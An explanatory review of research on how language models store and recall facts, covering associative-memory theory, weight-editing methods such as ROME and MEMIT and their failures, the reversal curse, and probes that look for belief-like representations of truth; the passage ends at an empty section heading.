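Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, and its 32 layers have 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold about 16 billion bits. If each fact takes 50 bits, that is enough for about 320 million facts, or about 700 per neuron.

Fifty bits per fact is a generous assumption, since that would cover one of Allen-Zhu and Li's entire biographies. Recording which of 1,000 languages is someone's mother tongue takes only 10 bits. At 10 bits per fact, the model could hold 1.6 billion facts, or about 3,500 per neuron. If it stored only 1 bit per weight, it could still hold about 350 facts per neuron at 50 bits each.

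This rules out giving every fact its own neuron. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly that design because it keeps the mathematics simple. Its MLP has three neurons for every pairing of a subject with a possible answer. Each neuron's activation is the square of its match with the input. If the input is "Marie Curie" and "nationality", the neuron for Curie and Poland matches both parts, so its match is 2 and its activation is 4. Neurons that match only one part have an activation of 1, and no wrong answer gets more than 2 in total. The memory never makes a mistake, and its neurons are easy to label. But with 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, it needs 3 million neurons, over six times as many as Llama 3.1 8B has.

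A fact is a link between features, and the weights hold the links. Storing more facts than there are neurons therefore doesn't imply that the neurons are in superposition, with many features sharing each of them. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights: two lists of 4,096 input weights and an output vector of 4,096 numbers. At 2 bits per weight, that is enough for about 490 facts of 50 bits. The attention heads and the vocabulary tables account for the rest of the 700 facts per neuron.

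Ten neurons could hold 1,000 facts if the facts were the native languages of 1,000 people. Each neuron would stand for one language, so it would have a clear label. It would fire for the people who grew up speaking that language and add the language to the stream. This is possible because each neuron's input weights can distinguish native speakers of its language from everyone else.

### Adding facts together in one table

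An older idea, which goes back to models of memory from the 1970s, needs no neurons at all. An associative memory stores many pairs of vectors in a single table of weights. Each pair has a key k, which stands for the question (such as the mother tongue of Angela Merkel), and a value v, which stands for the answer. The table is the sum of one simple table per fact:

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

In the table vᵢkᵢᵀ, the entry in row *a* and column *b* is the *a*-th number of vᵢ times the *b*-th number of kᵢ. To ask for fact *j*, one multiplies W by its key:

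Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ · kⱼ) + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · kⱼ), summed over all the other facts

If the keys have length 1, the first term is the right answer's vector. The second term is cross-talk, the sum of all the other answers' vectors, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the key in the question. If all the keys were perpendicular, there would be no cross-talk, but a space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* perpendicular keys.

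Random keys overlap only slightly, so the table can hold many more facts than its vectors have dimensions. Suppose the vectors have 4,096 dimensions and the table holds 100,000 facts. Two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/64. Cross-talk from the other facts shifts each answer's score by about √100,000/4,096, or 0.08, while the right answer scores about 1. The highest-scoring wrong answer might reach 0.4, so the table still returns the right one. With a million facts, the typical shift is 0.24 and the highest-scoring wrong answer would reach about 1.3, so the table would often return a wrong answer.

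In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Alberto Bietti proved that the number of facts a memory of this kind can store grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the table, d², rather than the number of dimensions, d. They proved a similar result for MLP layers. They also showed that a transformer with a single layer can answer every question about an artificial set of facts if either its attention tables or its MLP has enough weights, so training can put the facts in either. This fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found when they removed the MLP layers.

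Researchers could also follow training in a simplified version of this transformer. The model at first answers from the relation alone, naming a plausible language whoever the person is, and later learns to take the person into account. The relation heads in Pythia-2.8b give the same kind of answer as the model does at first.

The proofs assume that the vectors point in random directions, but those in real language models do not. The simple table also uses its weights inefficiently. In the example above, storing each fact means specifying one of 100,000 answers, which takes about 17 bits. The table therefore holds only about 0.1 bits per weight, a twentieth of what Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

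### Building an MLP around a list of facts

Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, has gone further and calculated weights for MLPs that store any given list of facts efficiently. A counting argument gives the minimum size they aim for. If there are F facts and V possible answers to each, there are V^F possible lists, and it takes F log₂ V bits to identify one. With a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of weights must therefore grow at least in proportion to F log V.

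*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives the first explicit construction to reach this rate, for some sets of vectors. The MLP turns each key into a short code, then expands the code into a vector that points to the right answer. The code's length needs to grow only with log F, because a short list of numbers can distinguish a great many answers. The construction used 5 to 150 times fewer weights than Nichani's, depending on the case.

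The best vector for the MLP to output is often not the answer's own. For example, if the vector for "Austrian" points in the same direction as the one for "German" but is twice as long, outputting the vector for "German" gives "Austrian" the higher score. Outputting a vector in the opposite direction makes "German" win, because its score is then less negative. Dugan and colleagues devised a measure of how tightly the answers are packed in this sense. It was a very good predictor of how large an MLP needs to be to store a set of facts, both for MLPs trained in the usual way and for constructed ones.

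In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, published a simpler recipe. ("Hebbian" refers to the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose theory of learning inspired associative memories.) Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, with random weights, and multiplies them together. Its output vector is the sum of all the answers' vectors, each multiplied by how strongly the neuron responds to that fact's key. The result is an associative memory in which the overlap between two keys is roughly squared:

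MLP(x) ≈ Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · x)²

Squaring helps because it shrinks small overlaps much more than large ones. An overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.01, while a perfect match stays at 1. The approximation adds some noise of its own, which falls as the number of neurons grows. For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every other by at least

1 − C√(F log F / md)

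where m is the number of neurons, d the number of dimensions and C a constant. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, md is 14,336 × 4,096, or about 59 million. F log F reaches that at about 3.9 million facts. Leaving the constant aside, that is about 270 facts per neuron, so figures in the hundreds are not at all strange in theory.

When the vectors bunch together, as they do in real models, the guarantee gets weaker. If the keys for two German chancellors are similar, a question about one partly retrieves the facts about the other. Garcia and colleagues extended their formula to cover this, and its predictions closely matched the margins they measured.

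#### Can a transformer use such an MLP?

A constructed MLP can hold the facts and still be useless to the rest of the network. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to make several changes to a one-layer transformer before it would read facts from their MLP instead of memorising them elsewhere. They removed the residual connections, which would have let information bypass the MLP, and fixed some of the attention weights so that attention could not store facts too. The transformer then recalled over 99 percent of the facts. Removing the residual connections is a drastic change, though, since every layer of a real language model communicates through the residual stream.

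Garcia and colleagues showed why it isn't enough for an MLP to give the right answer the highest score. In their test, an attention head has to find a key in a string of junk tokens and pass it to the MLP. The head always picks up a little of the junk as well. An MLP that scores the right answers only slightly above the others gets many of these questions wrong, and accuracy becomes high only when the margin is large.

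In their blog post on the work, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues argue that constructing an MLP lets them understand exactly how it stores facts. This is true of the MLPs they build. The evidence that it extends to trained MLPs is that both kinds need weights in the same proportion to the number of facts. But the 2025 and 2026 constructions both achieve this proportion and work quite differently, so we can't tell from this match which mechanism a trained model uses, if it uses either.

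The 2026 paper also proves that any MLP with a single layer of neurons, trained or not, is exactly equal to an associative memory built from examples of its own inputs and outputs, after a correction for how its neurons' activations vary together. This theorem gives no information about what training stored in the MLP, because the examples can be almost any sufficiently varied set of inputs. One could rewrite the same MLP as a memory of chess positions or of random vectors. The key-value formula for MLP layers has the same weakness, since it fits untrained networks too.

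### Keeping the facts in the subject's vector

These constructions all treat the vectors for subjects as given and put the facts in the tables that process them. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the facts in the subject vectors. Each person's vector is a row of blocks, one for each relation. Merkel's vector would have "German" in the block for mother tongue and "Hamburg" in the block for birthplace. The MLP stores no facts and lets through only the block that matches the relation in the question.

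They prove that for N subjects and R relations, the vectors need only about R log N dimensions, and the MLP needs about as many neurons. If the number of subjects grows from a thousand to a million, log N only doubles. The total number of weights is still similar, because every subject needs its own vector, and the facts are now stored in the table of vectors instead of the MLP.

To see whether training finds this solution, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. The models learned all the facts with vectors of 128 dimensions. That is at most 1.5 bits of information per number in the table of vectors, which is consistent with the capacity measurements. When they fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, the models needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations, because the facts now had to go into the other weights.

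In the most convincing experiment, they froze a trained model and made up a new set of facts. They calculated new vectors for the subjects, in the format the model had learned, and gave them to the unchanged MLP, which got a substantial share of the new facts right. An MLP that had memorised particular pairs of subjects and answers could not have done this.

When models had too few dimensions, about 80 percent of their errors were correct facts about the right subject that answered a different question. For example, a model asked for Merkel's mother tongue might say "Hamburg", her birthplace. Chance would produce this in 0.4 percent of cases. In a comparison at similar accuracy, such errors were about half as common when the subjects' vectors were held fixed.

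The design has trouble with questions that take several steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer directly, the model would need either a very large MLP or a vector for x that already contains the answer to every chain of questions. With 16 relations, there are 256 chains of two steps and 4,096 of three. If the model can write down the wife's name first, it can look up her vector and use that to find her mother. Vectors of the original size are then nearly big enough. This gives one reason models recall more when they write out their reasoning.

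#### Does this happen in language models?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same structure in five trained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to map the vector at a subject's last token to the direction for the answer's first token. In the three models they tested on facts from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the right token first 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. The probes did best about three quarters of the way through the network.

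So the vectors of real models come to contain many answers in an easily readable form. But this evidence comes only from probes, and the researchers say they have established the mechanism causally only in their small models. Those models also differ from language models in a more basic way, because each subject is one token with its own row in the table. A language model has rows for "Angela" and "Merkel" but none for the pair, and it shares those rows with every other Angela and Merkel. It cannot keep facts about the chancellor in the table, so its early layers must assemble a vector that contains them. The geometric account may describe well how a model selects an answer from that vector, but the lookup that filled the vector would still depend on the layers' weights.

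### Do the neurons need superposition?

Linsefors argues that a language model can hold more facts than it has neurons without superposition in its MLP layers. She limits her claim to well-trained models near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity can store facts without compressing them.

A neuron that stands for a single language can still hold many facts about who speaks it. In 1965, Thomas Cover showed that a unit that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold can typically sort about twice as many points into two arbitrary groups as it has input weights. With 4,096 inputs, one such neuron could learn which of about 8,000 people speak German, even if their names give no clue, and so store thousands of one-bit facts under one label. Real neurons are not simple thresholds, and one working at this limit would be very sensitive to noise, so the practical number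 is lower. In a modest real example, the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found serves two unrelated facts.

Her claim that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference is less persuasive for recall. The MLPs that Garcia and colleagues build are an extreme case of superposition. Every neuron takes part in storing every fact and none has a sensible label, yet the MLPs store facts at the best possible rate. Interference stays small because each question requires only one fact at a time. It is a bigger problem when a model has to combine many features over many layers, which language models have to do as well as recall facts.

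Linsefors also thinks that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models do it anyway. Theory predicts that a model computing in superposition should correct errors in a way that favours the directions of its features over other directions. They found that models were robust to small disturbances of activations in the residual stream, and they interpret their results as evidence for this kind of correction. This weakens Linsefors's argument that correction isn't worthwhile, but it does not show that the neurons are in superposition. She accepts that features overlap in the residual stream, and a model might need to correct errors there even if each of its neurons had only one function.

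Her evidence from Goodfire's VPD method is also hard to apply to facts, because the method could easily miss a component used only for facts about one obscure person. If it did find every component, having so few would mean that many facts share each one, as they do in the neuron for German speakers.

The evidence from trained models favours her more than the theory does. If models stored facts by the Stanford group's 2026 recipe, the neurons involved would look like noise, but Shone and Dunlap could interpret what most of the neurons add to the stream. Their finding does not explain how the early layers match names to facts, which Google DeepMind's team could not explain either.

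Models trained on invented biographies would be a good way to test this, because the experimenter knows every attribute of every person. If Linsefors is right, the neurons that do the lookup should fire for people who share an attribute, such as a university or a city. If the model has learned something closer to the random recipe, each neuron should fire for an arbitrary set of people that no attribute explains.

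## What do attempts to change a fact reveal?

A researcher who knew exactly how a model stores the link between Angela Merkel and German should be able to change it to French without changing anything else. Knowledge editing tests this by changing selected weights, then asking the model about the edited fact, facts that should have changed with it, and facts that should have stayed the same. The best methods nearly always produce the new answer to the original question, at least in the usual tests. They do much worse on the other two kinds of question, and even successful edits are weak evidence about where the model stored the fact.

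### Rewriting one entry

Meng and colleagues designed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test their conclusion that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts at the last token of the subject. It treats the output weights of one such layer as an associative memory, W. Changing Merkel's mother tongue to French takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Run about 50 short texts that end in "Angela Merkel" through the model and record the activations of the layer's neurons at "Merkel". Their average is the key, k*.
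2. Find the value. Use gradient descent to search for a vector v* that makes the model answer "French" when it replaces the layer's output at "Merkel". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Angela Merkel is a", so that she remains a politician.
3. Change the table so that k* returns v*, while other keys return nearly what they did before.

The third step has an exact solution:

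W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first bracket is the difference between the output the researcher wants and the table's current output. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys the layer normally receives, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Merkel's key by the inverse of C picks out what distinguishes it from the other keys. The change to the table is a single column of numbers times a single row, which makes it rank-one. Of all the tables that return v* for k*, the new one has the smallest total squared error on the stored pairs.

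A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let (1, 0) mean German and (0, 1) mean French. Merkel's key is (1, 0) and Helmut Kohl's is (1, 1). A table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) returns German for both, and we want to change only Merkel's language to French. Summing kkᵀ over the two keys gives a C with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so C⁻¹k* is (1, −1) and the denominator is 1. The gap v* − Wk* is (−1, 1). The formula therefore adds a table with rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), giving a new table with rows (0, 1) and (1, −1). The new table returns French for Merkel and still returns German for Kohl. Without C, the edit would have changed Kohl's language to French too, because his key overlaps with Merkel's.

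This works perfectly only because there are two keys in two dimensions. A third German speaker with the key (1, 0.5) would now get (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the languages. Including that key in C would spread the error across the keys but not remove it. In GPT-2 XL, the keys have 6,400 dimensions, but the layer has to handle many more keys than that.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. In 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one almost every time, and 96 percent of the time when they reworded the prompt. After the Curie edit, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. For similar subjects they had not edited, the true answer remained more probable 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning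 on the false statement reduced that figure to 40 percent. Editing "knowledge neurons" barely worked, making the false answer more probable in 29 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent in the unedited model.

### Thousands of facts at once

ROME forces the table to return exactly v* for k*, which is reasonable for one fact. Thousands of such demands on one table would leave little room for what it already holds. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore relaxed the demand. Their method, MEMIT, minimises the total squared error over the old and new pairs together, and *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between the two methods' objectives. The change to the table is

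Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K contains all the new keys side by side, and R contains the gap between the wanted and current outputs for each key. C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old knowledge gets. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). It works upwards one layer at a time and recalculates the activations after each, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

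After the team inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one 99 percent of the time, and 89 percent of the time on reworded prompts. For similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable 74 percent of the time, down from 84 percent before the edits. When the team applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model scored about 50 percent on all three measures, no better than chance.

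### Editing works where tracing does not point

On average, ROME worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where tracing had shown the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one in nine different layers.

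The strength of a fact's tracing effect in a layer was almost unrelated to how well editing that layer worked. In layer 6, where researchers usually edit GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 percent.

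This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the largest possible gain in every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the conclusion also held for reworded prompts, for other editing methods, and for attempts to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these combinations, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variation.

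Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows which activations carry a fact towards the answer, while editing shows where a change can alter that answer. They also suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers have contributed. If so, many layers could store a given fact, even if only a few actually do.

The second step of ROME makes overriding likely because it searches for any output that produces the new answer, regardless of how the model stored the old one. In the earlier example, 30 neurons put "German" 4 points ahead of "French". An edit that adds 10 points to "French" somewhere else would change the answer without changing any of the 30 neurons.

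In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman and colleagues suggest another explanation, that an edit succeeds if it intervenes at one of the steps the model needs to process the subject, whether or not the fact is stored there. This could explain why the early and middle layers are good places to edit, but they did not test it with any edits. It also doesn't easily explain why ROME still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28. In the two models they studied, the subject's vector was usually ready within the first ten layers. If GPT-J is similar, overriding better explains successful edits that late.

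A successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Reviews of the field still assume that it does. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends finding the responsible component first and then changing it, and cites the ROME and MEMIT papers for the claim that MLP weights densely encode facts. The experiments of Hase and colleagues give little reason to expect that finding the component first will improve the edit.

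### Facts that should change together

Changing one fact usually requires changing others. If Merkel's mother tongue were French, the mother tongue of the chancellor who succeeded Gerhard Schröder would be French too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test such consequences. They counted only edits that had worked, and asked only follow-up questions for which the model had known the relevant facts beforehand.

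One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The scores below are for GPT-2 XL and average over many edits of each kind:

| What should be true after the edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts about the subject stay the same (Prince's mother) | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Facts that follow logically change (the new sibling also has Prince as a sibling) | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The model can combine the edit with facts about the new answer (the profession of Prince's sibling) | 37.9% | 35.3% |
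| The model can reach the edit through another subject (the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records) | 37.7% | 39.1% |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the idea that these methods change one fact and nothing else. CounterFact checks whether editing a fact about one person affects facts about other people, but not whether it affects other facts about the same person. GPT-2 XL lost most of those other facts after an edit.

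Larger models did better, but average scores over all six kinds of test ranged only from 38 to 66 percent. The edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". The consequences of an edit were harder to get right for famous people, perhaps because more facts depend on any fact about them. When ROME failed on a version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights, the model kept its old answer in only about a fifth of the cases the researchers examined. More often it gave no real answer, or a wrong or irrelevant one.

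The design of ROME probably explains some of these failures. The new entry takes effect only when a key close to the subject's reaches the edited layer. The phrase "the founder of Paisley Park Records" does not contain Prince's name, so the model has to identify him from the description. If it does so after the edited layer, the new entry has no effect.

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points. The model could therefore draw many of the right conclusions from the new fact in its prompt that it failed to draw after ROME had written it into the weights.

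*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still finds a significant gap between performance on edited facts and on the facts that follow from them. *CRANE* (2026) describes a further problem in models that take both images and text and write out their reasoning before they answer. Methods that changed the weights enough for an edit to generalise also destroyed the format of the model's reasoning, while methods that changed the weights less preserved the format but did not generalise.

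### Letting the model finish its own answer

The scores for the edited fact itself were also too high. Suppose an edit is meant to teach a model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. In the usual test, the evaluator gives the model each correct token of the answer before checking the next one, so even a model that gets "Horacio" wrong is given "Horacio" before it has to predict "Coppola". The test also stops the model once its output is as long as the right answer, so nobody sees what it would have written afterwards.

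*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edited models on ordinary quiz and search questions that they had got wrong before editing. The models wrote and ended their own answers, and another language model judged the answers. Six methods, including one that scored 1 percent, averaged 38.5 percent on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96 percent in the usual kind of test. ROME scored 58.5 percent, a fairer figure for the methods discussed here but still far below the 95.5 percent it scored on the same questions in the usual test.

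Most of the difference came from what the models wrote after the answer. On Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 95 percent when the evaluator cut the output to the right length and 48 percent when the model stopped on its own. Some models kept repeating the answer. One correctly gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Such errors would matter to users, but they are weaker evidence that the edit failed to change the fact.

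The results after many edits are harder to excuse. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME's score fell to 0.1 percent on all three models they tested, and MEMIT scored no higher than 0.2 percent. A form of fine-tuning scored about 40 percent, but it left the models scoring only about 9 percent on unrelated questions.

### Why edits pile up, and how to stop it

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already reported this decay in GPT-J. As ROME or MEMIT edits accumulated, they increasingly affected other facts, and the model forgot earlier edits. MEMIT lost almost three times fewer earlier edits than ROME, and a single MEMIT edit was less likely to disable the model.

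*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helped explain a cause of the decay by working out how large the edited weights can become. The upper limit grows in proportion to the number of edits if a method calculates each change without regard to earlier ones, but only with the logarithm of that number if the method protects the keys of earlier edits. On Llama 3 8B, methods of both kinds failed after about 2,000 edits, whereas MEMIT still worked with 10,000 edits made in one batch.

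Liu and colleagues then derived a rule for making edits one at a time that always gives the same table as making them all in a single batch. It adds each new key to C and corrects the table by the gap between the wanted output and the table's current output. With this rule, the limit on the weights no longer grows with the number of edits, although rounding errors can still build up in practice.

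An editing method can satisfy its own equations for a single batch of edits and still leave the model unable to answer questions properly. When Yang and colleagues gave MEMIT 1,000 edits in one batch, it scored below 30 percent on their stricter test.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied another group of editing methods, some of which remain stable over 20,000 edits. Each method calculates a signal for how the layer's output should change to produce the new answer, then rescales it by the average and spread of all the signals so far. The methods collapsed when this rescaling was removed. With rescaling, later edits worked better after the earlier edits than without them, because the averages had become more accurate. Ma and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, successive changes become nearly perpendicular and so interfere less with each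 other.

*HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to choose which layers to edit for each fact. In the examples it presents, both early and recent edits still hold after 20,000 changes to Llama 3 8B, while other methods often produce broken text. So it may be worth choosing layers fact by fact, even though causal tracing is a poor guide to the choice. None of these three advances depended on finding out how the model had stored the original facts.

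### Facts that work in one direction

Edits also fail to change the same fact stated in reverse. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME needs separate edits to change "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", because the first edit attaches a value to the key for the Space Needle and adds nothing to the key for Seattle.

Ordinary training has the same limitation, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as descriptions of films followed by the names of their directors. Given a description, the model produced the right name 97 percent of the time. When the training text had put the name before the description, the same test almost always failed, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people,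 naming a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but naming the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time.

An associative memory would behave the same way. Multiplying the entry vkᵀ by v does not return k, so the reverse question needs its own entry. In 2024, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved a related result for simplified models, including a one-layer transformer. Next-word prediction on text that puts A before B strengthens the link from A to B, but does not automatically strengthen the link from B to A.

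The reversal curse affects what a model recalls from its weights, not its ability to understand the relation. Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that models handled reversals better when they read the facts in the prompt than when they learned them by fine-tuning. They narrowed this gap by having a model write out what followed from the facts, including their reversals, and adding those sentences to the training data. Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta had earlier improved reverse recall by also training models on text with the word order reversed but the names kept intact.

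Training a model to fill in missing words in any order also helps. LLaDA, a diffusion language model from 2025, could recall the previous line of a classical Chinese poem almost as well as the next one, whereas GPT-4o was much better at the next line. A model that learns only from left to right can learn either "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" or "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" without learning the other.

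## Do models have beliefs, and can they be found?

A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, so completing a sentence correctly is weak evidence of belief. People who say that a model stores a belief may mean any of three things:

- an association, which makes one piece of text likely to follow another, as "German" follows "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is";
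- a representation of truth, meaning that the model's activations differ in some consistent way between true statements and false ones, such as "Merkel's mother tongue is German" and "Merkel's mother tongue is French";
- a commitment, which guides what the model says and does in many situations, so that it would also correct a user who said Merkel grew up speaking French.

Most experiments on recall and editing test associations, and an association can be far from a commitment. Fouilhé and colleagues showed this with prompts that contained false capitals. How often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital shifted by 95 percentage points depending on whether the prompt ended with a question or with words like "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A person whose answers varied this much with the phrasing would not seem to have a settled view.

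### What would count as a belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains tomorrow than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that nobody can pay a language model, and that it might not care about money anyway. On the other hand, researchers can read all of its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, and they set four conditions for calling it belief-like:

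- Accuracy: it should mark "Paris is in France" as true, and be right about most other things the model ought to know. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model performs well.
- Coherence: if it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
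- Uniformity: it should take the same form for statements about cities as for statements about numbers. Otherwise researchers could not use it to find out what the model believes about a new subject.
- Use: the model should rely on it when it produces text. Suppose it is raining and a user asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should give worse advice.

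A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy alone is not enough, because researchers can only check it on settled facts, which have other properties in common. For instance, most Westerners believe them, and they are easy to verify online. A probe that scores well may have found one of those properties instead of truth. Testing for coherence does not rule out these properties either, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent. Use is the hardest condition to test because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help a model whether it was informing people or deceiving them.

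### Looking for consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a representation of truth without telling their probe which statements were true. They relied on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. Their method has three steps:

1. Write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations at the end of each text.
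2. Subtract the average activation for "Yes" texts from every "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which word is there.
3. Train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

Training makes the following quantity small, averaged over all the questions:

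[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by giving 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the smaller of the two probabilities. The two terms add up to 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.13 for 0.9 and 0.8. Swapping the two probabilities does not change the total, so the method separates the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

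The probe was right 71.2 percent of the time on average across five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on the correct answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall. This would be expected if the model internally represented the correct answer while writing a different one, but most of the other models were not misled. On GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as current chatbots, the probe scored 61.7 percent, where guessing would give about 50.

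The deeper problem is that a probe can be consistent without tracking truth. A probe that gave the answers of a consistent flat-earther could reach a loss of zero. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes how the method can go wrong in practice. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, which is the wording of the answer. The probe then picks up the next most prominent difference, which may have nothing to do with knowledge.

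### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labelled statements instead. They wanted statements that were simple and beyond dispute, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", which is false. They ran these through Llama 2 models and recorded the activations at the full stop, where earlier patching experiments had suggested that the model gathers information about the whole statement. They then subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

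θ = μ_true − μ_false

The result, θ, is a candidate direction for truth. Researchers can classify a new statement by measuring how far its activation extends along θ. In the larger models, directions learned from statements on one subject often correctly classified statements on another. For example, probes trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with more than 95 percent accuracy.

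To test whether the model uses this direction, Marks and Tegmark gave it two statements about Spanish words labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. When the third statement was false, they added θ to the activations and measured how far the model's preference moved towards TRUE. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means the model preferred TRUE as strongly as it normally does for a true statement. They had taken θ from statements about cities and their negations, which had nothing to do with Spanish.

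In the model with 13 billion weights, adding θ to false statements scored 0.85, and subtracting it from true ones scored 0.97. The directions found by logistic regression, a standard way to train probes, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although those probes classified the statements about equally well. Two probes can therefore detect the same information in a model even when only one finds a direction that strongly affects the output.

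Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the direction they had found merely tracked how probable the text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, though it would make the statement false. Among negated statements like this, the more probable ones tend to be false, and probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on them. This is good evidence that the truth probes detect something other than probability.

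The intervention gives less clear evidence. A direction based only on how probable a text was also changed the 13-billion-weight model's labels, with scores of 0.70 and 0.54, possibly because the true statements about Spanish words were nearly always the probable ones. The experiment also tested only whether the direction affected how the model labelled statements as true or false. The evidence of a commitment would be much better if changing the same direction also changed the model's advice about umbrellas.

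### What happens when the statements change

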